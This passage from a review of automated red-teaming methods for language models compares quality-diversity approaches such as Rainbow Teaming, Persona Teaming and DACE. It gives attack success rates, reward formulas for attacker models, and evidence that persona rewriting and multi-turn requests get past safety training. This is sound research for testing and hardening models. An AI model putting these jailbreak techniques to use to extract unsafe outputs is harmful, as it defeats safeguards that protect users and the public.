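| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 74% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6% | 75% | 86% |
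| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 82% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B | 59% | 92% | 96% |

Choosing the best prompt instead of the median one adds 4 to 12 percentage points. The gap between the best prompt and a typical one is probably much larger, because the median is taken only over prompts that passed the 0.6 threshold.

Dang and colleagues' rerun of Rainbow Teaming had a far lower success rate than the original's 92–98%. They tested different models, ran half as many iterations and used a mutator with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. An archive's success rate therefore depends on the strength of the search as well as on the model under test. In a separate test on 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had much less success with two small commercial models, succeeding on 29% of the requests with GPT-4o mini and 6% with GPT-4.1 nano.

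### Checking which cell a prompt belongs to

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, classify prompts after writing them. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Ten of the styles resemble those in Rainbow Teaming. The eleventh is a plain, direct request, which gives the style attribute a neutral value that Rainbow Teaming's grid lacked.

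Wang and colleagues train four small language models as attackers instead of mutating stored prompts. Each model specialises in some of the styles. The reward for a prompt is the product of three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the intended risk category, and that the prompt has the intended style. An effective attack in the wrong cell therefore gets a low reward. For example, if the first two probabilities are 90% but the style probability is 20%, the reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16.

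When classifiers assigned the cells, Rainbow Teaming filled 40% to 66% of the grid on three models, while the specialised attackers filled 96% to 98%. This shows that a full archive can depend on accepting the mutator's labels without checking them. It doesn't prove that the original archive was mislabelled to the same degree, because the grid, starting prompts and target models were different.

The classifiers can be wrong too, and the attackers had been trained to satisfy them, so Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles. The sum of each cell's best score fell by 2% to 10%, and their method still scored higher than the two other methods they rechecked.

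The risk categories also depend partly on the response. Llama Guard classifies the prompt and response together, so the same prompt may be placed in different cells for different models. This is closer to the original MAP-Elites, which measures what a solution does, than to a covering array, whose rows describe only the prompt.

### Adding personas without adding cells

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds personas to RainbowPlus as an extra rewriting step. The mutator writes as a particular person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, but the archive has no persona attribute. This avoids multiplying the number of cells, but it leaves the combinations of personas with the archive's attributes uncontrolled.

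GPT-4o served as the mutator, the target and the judge. RainbowPlus alone had a success rate of 11%. Two personas of ordinary users raised it to 13%, a political strategist to 18% and a historical revisionist to 28%. The last result may be largely due to style, because the persona set requests in the past, and RainbowPlus already has a "historical scenario" style.

Deng and colleagues also had a language model invent a persona to suit each prompt.

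| Invented personas | With category and style rewriting | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | not tested |
| Ordinary users | 15% | 8% |
| Expert attackers | 23% | 16% |

Expert personas did better than ordinary ones in both columns. The cell for prompts with neither kind of rewriting is missing, and we would need it to tell whether personas and the other changes interact.

The invented personas have no fixed list of values, and the search with expert personas produced 200 different ones. Coverage has no meaning for such an attribute until someone groups the personas into a few classes. A reader also may not be able to infer the persona from the prompt. A prompt containing "As a concerned stay-at-home mom" is easy to label, but one about selectively interpreting studies for a campaign could come from many people besides a political strategist.

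### Turning coverage into a training reward

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the grid to train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. Its grid has 120 cells, from 12 risk categories and ten attack styles. Two of the original 14 categories were dropped: sexual content, because the judge too often flagged harmless prompts, and code-interpreter abuse, because the defending model had no tools to abuse. Both are sound reasons to leave a value out of an input model, although dropping sexual content also leaves a real risk untested.

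The attacker earns a bonus for attacks in neglected cells. Let H be the *entropy* of the stored attacks, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the grid. The bonus for a new attack is

max(0, increase in H from this attack / largest increase possible from any cell).

For example, suppose a grid of three cells holds six, three and one attacks. The next attack earns a bonus of 0 in the first cell, 0.19 in the second and 1, the maximum, in the third. A failed attack still earns half the bonus, which encourages the attacker to explore difficult cells. Ordinary t-way coverage would give no credit for another attack in any of the three cells, because each already contains one.

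Over the last 15 training steps, the attacker reached 88% of the cells. MAGIC, an earlier method without the bonus, reached 46%. When Yu and colleagues removed the bonus from their own method, coverage fell to 35%. This is better evidence of the bonus's effect than the comparison with MAGIC, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The comparison with MAGIC also involved different labelling, since the new attacker labels each prompt with its cell, while the researchers had to label MAGIC's prompts afterwards.

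The attacker visited many more cells than MAGIC but spread its attacks only slightly more evenly. Its entropy was 3.46, compared with 3.38 for MAGIC. These figures correspond to attacks spread equally over about 32 and 29 cells. The attacker apparently made only a few attacks in most of the cells it visited.

The defending model became much safer against the kind of attack in the grid. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 70% before training, 20% after training with MAGIC and 7% after training with the new method. Some of this improvement may come from a second change, which trains the defender again on earlier attacks.

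Yu and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. The grid describes only single prompts, so the defender had not trained on such attacks. These attacks succeeded on 95% of harmful requests before training and still succeeded on 79% afterwards.
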